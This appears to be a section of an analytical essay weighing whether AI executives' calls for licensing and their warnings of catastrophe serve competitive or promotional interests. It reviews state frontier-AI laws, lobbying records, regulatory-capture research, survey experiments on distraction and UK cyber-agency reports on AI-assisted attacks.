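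A license can cost far more than the paperwork, because the developer has to wait for it. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $60 million during a six-month review. Google could keep selling its previous model in the meantime. Stigler cited a finding that the administrative cost of federal reviews, including the delay, added 5 to 6 percent to the price of natural gas sold across state lines.

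An agency that issues licenses can also refuse or delay them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely in industries like AI, where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials would probably depend on the companies they license for advice about what is dangerous. If Suleyman's plan would protect large companies, the protection would come from the agency's discretion and delays, and exempting small firms would remove most of it.

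Groups other than AI companies might also capture such an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the livelihoods of many established groups, including lawyers, educators and media companies. If these groups gained influence over the regulator, large AI companies could regret having asked for one.

### What have states actually passed?

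The United States has no federal licensing system for AI, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
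| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are close to the right-hand column of the previous table. In California, smaller companies that train frontier models still have some lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, but an ordinary start-up has none. Even if an Illinois audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $500 million would pay only 1% of its revenue, and Microsoft would pay a negligible share. The thresholds put the burden on the companies that critics accuse of wanting protection from competitors, and they seem to contain nothing like the Texas truck limits.

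An exemption based on revenue can miss dangerous models, because a model can be dangerous without making money. In 2023 Inflection had thousands of advanced chips and hardly any revenue, so it would have escaped the main duties under SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power, which could have covered a company like Inflection. Before the act was final, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a change to a revenue threshold, which helped well-funded start-ups. She also negotiated a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which helped large companies.

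### What did the companies ask for?

If large AI companies wanted licensing to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have kept asking for it. Several asked in 2023. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the Senate to create an agency that would license large AI models and set tests for them to pass before release. He said he didn't want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." Later that month, Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them.

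Even then, OpenAI was less keen on regulation in Europe. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A few days after his Senate testimony, Altman also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if the act proved too strict, but he soon withdrew the threat.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exempted nearly every start-up. It would have required developers to be able to shut those models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. These requirements were much closer to the technical steps in *The Coming Wave* than anything Congress has passed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If the large companies had wanted safety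 rules that would protect them from competitors, the bill was a very good chance to get them.

By May 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous". Microsoft's Brad Smith focused his testimony at the same hearing on electricity, skills and exports.

Political spending has also grown. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so they can't show that the money went toward weaker rules. The purpose of the new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, is clearer. In 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg all backed super PACs to promote policies friendly to the industry. *The New York Times* put the pledges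 at $200 million. Andreessen's firm and Brockman funded the same campaign, although Andreessen had accused AI executives two years earlier of plotting a cartel against start-ups.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and a month later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and made competitors publish one too. But those competitors were mostly companies as large as Anthropic or larger. The law imposed almost nothing on start-ups, so it did little to protect Anthropic from new entrants.

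### Why did they stop asking?

One explanation is that the companies never expected to get licensing. Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that the chance of American legislation was "very low". A chief executive who asks for a rule that Congress won't pass looks responsible without giving anything up.

Another explanation is that the companies' lead shrank. Rules that keep competitors out of the American market protect them less when Chinese laboratories release strong models that anyone can download. An American licensing requirement would delay OpenAI without stopping a developer in Hangzhou, so it might put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Sinofsky had warned that companies that ask for regulation tend to overestimate their lead.

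Politics also changed. In 2023 strict rules seemed possible, and companies may have thought it safer to help write them than to fight them. By 2025 the Trump administration opposed most AI regulation, so companies could hope to face very little of it. Altman could also have sincerely changed his mind about what licensing would do, although his new opinion suited OpenAI in 2025 about as well as his old one had in 2023.

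Critics should be careful with these explanations, because self-interest could explain both asking for licensing and opposing it. A testable version is that companies will support the cheapest rule they think they can get, and will ask for less when the threat of regulation fades. The record of OpenAI and Microsoft fits that version reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the idea that they had a lasting plan to use licensing to drive competitors out of business.

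### Steering the rules

Some critics of the industry had never relied on the moat theory. In a *Financial Times* column, which Today in the Markets reposted as *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, Marietje Schaake argued that executives were trying to "get ahead and set the tone" for rules they expected anyway. Schaake was a policy director at Stanford and was also advising the EU's competition chief. Senators had just asked Altman to suggest who should run a national AI regulator. She asked readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

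Amba Kak makes a similar argument. She is a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission and helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors regulation. She says public fear of AI has made it untenable for chief executives to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". This explains how a company can praise regulation in general while fighting most of the bills that would impose it. Unlike Andreessen, who wants fewer rules, Schaake and Kak conclude that lawmakers should write strong ones with less help from the industry.

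*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this wider kind of capture. Seven researchers met weekly for about ten months and listed 27 ways in which companies influence or escape regulation, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research. Pairs of them then read 100 news articles and marked every example, 249 in total. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

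Companies' efforts to shape public debate were the most common category, followed by breaking or bending existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The justification the articles mentioned most often was that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. The list has no separate entry for seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. That would be surprising if this were the industry's main strategy, and it suggests that companies more often gain by weakening rules or ignoring them.

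The count deserves some caution. The two readers of each article at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases out of 100 and none of the same ones in 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. The definition of capture is also broad enough to include ignoring copyright law, which is evading a rule rather than shaping it. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these tactics changed a law.

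### Suleyman's case

Suleyman's policies could have protected large companies, depending on how a government wrote them. Requiring a license of every developer would be a serious obstacle for start-ups, but he proposed licensing only the most advanced models, which would mainly affect companies already spending hundreds of millions of dollars. His opposition to complete openness is probably a bigger problem for small firms, because many of them build on models that others give away.

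It is less clear that Inflection would have gained. A license might have protected it from smaller companies, but the competitors that threatened it were Google and OpenAI, which could have paid for compliance far more easily. Suleyman proposed to license systems by how advanced they were, not by revenue, so Inflection would probably have needed a license while it was still losing money. The delay he mentioned, until models were 100 times larger, would have let Inflection build several more models first. Its competitors would have had the same freedom, so Inflection would have had no protection from them in the meantime.

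Inflection's founders also took different public positions on openness. Hoffman signed a public statement supporting Meta's open Llama 2 model in 2023, as Mollman notes, around the time Suleyman was promoting a book that warned against complete openness. If the book's policies were meant to protect the company, Hoffman's support for Llama 2 worked against that aim.

The charge that Suleyman proposed licensing to shield his own company from competitors became more plausible when he moved to Microsoft, a real incumbent that had endorsed licensing ten months earlier. But he had already published the proposal, so the job can't explain it. He also isn't known to have asked for license terms that would favor Microsoft or his previous company. Critics are right that his policies risk protecting incumbents, but they haven't shown that he proposed them for that reason. He should still have discussed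 the risk in the book's passage about his own bias.

### Schmidt's case

The charge of seeking regulation that protects large companies hardly applies to Schmidt, who mostly didn't ask for licensing. In 2023 he wanted companies to agree on their own limits and the government to stay out. Schaake criticized him for this, pointing out that lawmakers aren't experts in farming or medicine but regulate both. Birhane and colleagues list both self-regulation and the claim that lawmakers don't understand the technology among the arguments companies use to avoid binding rules. So a critic can reasonably accuse Schmidt of trying to keep rules weak, though he has since said political leaders should be in charge.

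Stigler's theory fits Schmidt's advice on chips better than it fits anything Schmidt has said about safety. NSCAI asked for subsidies for chip makers, and subsidies are the first item on Stigler's list. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer control over entry, because newcomers compete for a subsidy, but he made an exception for industries that are slow to expand. Chip making is slow to expand because a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

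The commission also recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment to China. Stigler counted tariffs as a form of control over entry, and export controls can have a similar effect by holding back foreign competitors. That could benefit American AI companies, including those Schmidt had invested in. But chip companies lose customers when Washington restricts sales to China. According to Gordon, Nvidia was getting as much as a quarter of its data center revenue there in 2023. Nvidia expected no immediate material effect from wider export controls, but warned that long-term restrictions would cause the United States to lose opportunities permanently. Schmidt's family foundation owned Nvidia shares, so export controls could help some of his financial interests and hurt others.

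## Do warnings of catastrophe promote the product or draw attention from present harms?

An executive could also profit from alarm without any help from regulators. Some critics say that calling AI dangerous advertises its power to investors and customers. Others say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from the harm AI is doing now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Critics often make these charges together, but the hype charge needs evidence that warnings attract money, while the diversion charge needs evidence that they reduce attention to other problems.

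### "Too dangerous to release"

The hype charge became much more common in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. Brian Phillips wrote in The Ringer that the AI industry had always relied on "wildly overwrought claims", many of them about the harm its products could do. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, considered this a plausible explanation for why people who say AI might destroy humanity keep building it. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus added that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after the announcement, and that two months later the company began selling the model with some guardrails.

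Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company released the public version, Fable 5, because it had become more confident in the guardrails. The system blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker model usually answers instead. The timing fits both accounts. It is also very hard to warn about a model's hacking ability without describing how good it is, so an honest warning might use the same words as an advertisement. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, recommends almost entirely discounting what AI companies say about their models until somebody else has checked it.

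Critics have also accused Suleyman of hype. A columnist for the Australian university UTS (2026) treated his February forecast about office work as part of the "AI hype train". The forecast is a fair target, because a company that believes most computer work will soon be automated has a good reason to buy AI from Microsoft. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to call him wrong.

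The charge fits *The Coming Wave* less well. Few people would choose Inflection's companion chatbot, Pi, because the company's founder had warned them about engineered pandemics, and Inflection had announced its $1.3 billion funding round ten weeks before the book came out. Whether the charge fits Schmidt depends on the warning, since an article about how fast war is changing helps to sell drones, while the worries about superintelligence in *Genesis* do not.

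### Most technology executives play the danger down

At the end of 2024, most heads of the largest technology companies were playing down fears of AI, though we would expect the whole industry to encourage them if fear sold the product. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had told *The New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos had called the idea overhyped. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so a company can sell a great deal of AI without encouraging fear of it.

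In 2016, when Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, he was asked about AI causing human extinction and replied that people would notice and turn the computers off, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mostly from people misusing it.

Some of the warnings are also older than the companies. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If the warnings had been effective advertising, he would probably have kept making them. A cynic could answer that a new laboratory needs alarm to attract its first backers and can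 drop it once it has a product. This suspicion of Altman is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

In September 2026, Samrat X and Sharma reported in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were all backing calls to slow AI down. They suspected the three men had self-serving reasons, but thought that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

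### Do investors reward fear?

There is very little direct evidence, and no study seems to have measured whether a company raises more money after its chief executive says AI is dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year when the warnings became prominent. They think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry, and find no evidence that the worry caused the investment. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so their conclusion deserves some of the same scrutiny as the executives' warnings. Still, ChatGPT as the cause of both is the simpler explanation and looks like the better one.

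Stock returns provide limited evidence on this question. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 and grouped them by type of harm. For each type, Shen compared the returns of companies whose shares tend to rise on days with unusually heavy coverage with those of companies whose shares tend to fall. The difference was reliable only for misinformation, where shares that rose with coverage earned about half a percentage point more per month than shares that fell, after standard adjustments for risk. But the peaks in that category came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act. Shen found no reliable pattern for news about malicious misuse, the main fear in *The Coming Wave*.

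This bears only indirectly on the hype charge. Shen tested whether investors want extra return for holding shares that are sensitive to a certain kind of news. Whatever the result, a company's shares could still jump when its chief executive warns of catastrophe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also had no publicly traded shares in those years.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) offers a theory in which some kinds of fear raise the price of AI shares. People who expect AI to take their income buy the shares as insurance. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' dividends more than triple. If there is a 1% chance of such a leap in each period, AI shares become about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. The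 risk of extinction has the opposite effect, because no one would be alive to use the payout.

If Chen is right, forecasts of mass unemployment, such as Suleyman's claim about office work, could raise AI share prices, while forecasts of human extinction could lower them. The model doesn't cover the engineered pandemics in Suleyman's book, though these would presumably be bad for investors too. This is only a theory. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explains in a preface that AI agents wrote most of the paper and that one of its other results contains an error.

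### The tobacco comparison

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about a future disaster so large that present harms look small. They can then claim that only they know how to prevent the disaster. Kayser-Bril considers this method new. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident.

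Kayser-Bril points to the spring of 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Musk and others then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. Kayser-Bril says Musk had done something similar in 2013, when he promoted a theoretical transport system called the hyperloop to block a high-speed railway in California.

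The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Kayser-Bril and the executives' defenders agree that companies don't normally tell customers their product may kill them, but the defenders take the warnings as a sign of sincerity. The contrast with tobacco doesn't show which side is right. But such warnings would be a strange strategy, because a frightened public may demand more regulation, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document or witness showing that AI companies planned it, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

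The charge of distraction is an odd one to make against Suleyman, because he has made it himself. In September 2023, the month his book came out, he called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" (Confino, 2023). He wanted people to discuss privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation instead. In another interview that year, he said talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off because it sounded completely speculative to them.

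He wasn't entirely consistent even then. In the conversation Confino describes, he also suggested that letting an AI improve itself should perhaps require a license, as handling anthrax does. Since November 2025 he has been building superintelligence and warning about losing control of it. A critic could reasonably ask what happened to the practical issues, including privacy, which was first on his list and which DeepMind got wrong with the hospital records.

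Of these authors, Huttenlocher has the record closest to what the critics describe, because he sat on Amazon's board when it opposed a report on the company's facial recognition service. But there is no sign that his book made it easier for the board to oppose the report.

### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

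Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

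The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. The last column gives the probability, corrected for the number of tests, of a result at least that strong if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a figure below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
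| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
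| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk from AI made participants somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and mostly didn't make them less worried about other harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

Only one result, from the second experiment, supports the critics. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. A calculation from the published figures suggests the effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small diversion of attention is therefore still possible, but a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely, at least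 among Americans. The third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect on them.

These are good experiments, but they test a narrow version of the charge. Five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to rank the dangers and could rate them all a ten, whereas a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

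The experiments are also slightly relevant to the charge of hype. Reading about catastrophe made AI seem more powerful, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But this was power to cause a disaster, and the article doesn't report whether anyone became more eager to use AI or invest in it.

### Were governments distracted?

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is about governments. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

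That sequence is suggestive, but other governments did act on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, so warnings of catastrophe evidently did little to distract him. Still, nobody knows what these governments would have done about present harms without the warnings of 2023, and a small diversion of effort would be nearly impossible to detect.

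Drawing some attention away from present harms might also be justified. In reply to the *Nature* editorial, *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, argues that a large enough danger deserves serious discussion even when the evidence for it is modest. Whether AI is dangerous enough to qualify is a separate question that people without a stake can help answer.

### Have the forecasts come true?

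Suleyman forecast in 2023 that AI would become cheap, spread widely and let small groups do enormous damage. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three staff at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that sells no AI, described how criminals were using AI agents to break into computer systems. Their account is close to a test of the first two parts of his forecast. Martin (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

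The attackers were combining software designed for testing an organization's defenses with cheap open models, or with other models they accessed through illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. Compared with human attackers, the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned instantly from their failures and cost little to run.

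So Suleyman was right that the technology would get cheaper and spread. The reference to open models also somewhat supports his position on openness, although the attackers could still have used the resellers if open models had been restricted.

But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. It found nothing like a small group with the power of an army. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. An agency trying to raise its budget by frightening people would probably have left most of this out.

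The timing also calls for caution. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering huge numbers of software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Reports of break-ins may take time to arrive, or attackers may have been doing well enough with old weaknesses that they hadn't needed the new ones.

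The finding that the attacks weren't novel may not last, because the November report described what criminals were doing with cheap tools, and the best models can evidently do more. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the government. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw.

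Suleyman's worst case, an engineered pandemic, has no such confirmation because it hasn't happened, but three years without one is weak evidence that one won't happen.

He also proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by selling things online. In 2023 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was plausible an AI could do this within two years with minor human help, such as someone to register the company and manage the bank account. No AI is publicly known to have passed by 2025, but this is weak evidence against his forecast, because he said only that it was plausible.

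### Large effects, but not as the insiders describe them

Some academics expect AI to change the world but doubt the executives' account of how. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think people and organizations will adapt much more slowly, and that this will set the pace of change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They accuse many AI chief executives of ignoring such bottlenecks and assuming that superintelligence will remove them. They see the same assumption in some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down.

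A law firm can't reorganize itself as fast as a laboratory can release a model, which counts against Suleyman's forecast that most office work would be automated within 18 months. This kind of delay may also explain why cyberattacks arrived before anything worse. A hacker can start using an AI agent immediately, while someone with an AI-designed virus would still have to make and spread it.

Schmidt reportedly says that AI that improves itself "is happening now". Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious about this too. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. They still take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously enough to plan on repeating the tests regularly with newer models.

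Like Suleyman, they expect highly capable models to be widely available, but they reject much of his remedy for misuse. He concludes that governments must try to contain the technology, while they conclude that society should prepare to withstand it, and call resilience the most neglected defense. The NCSC's November report fits their view better, because good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those attacks however many people had the models, though resilience against a pandemic is much harder to arrange.

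Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest, since they were announcing a new nonprofit to study these questions. But they don't sell AI, and they had disputed the industry's predictions long before they had a nonprofit to promote. They support the executives' claim that AI matters a great deal, but give readers a good reason to doubt the dates the executives predict.
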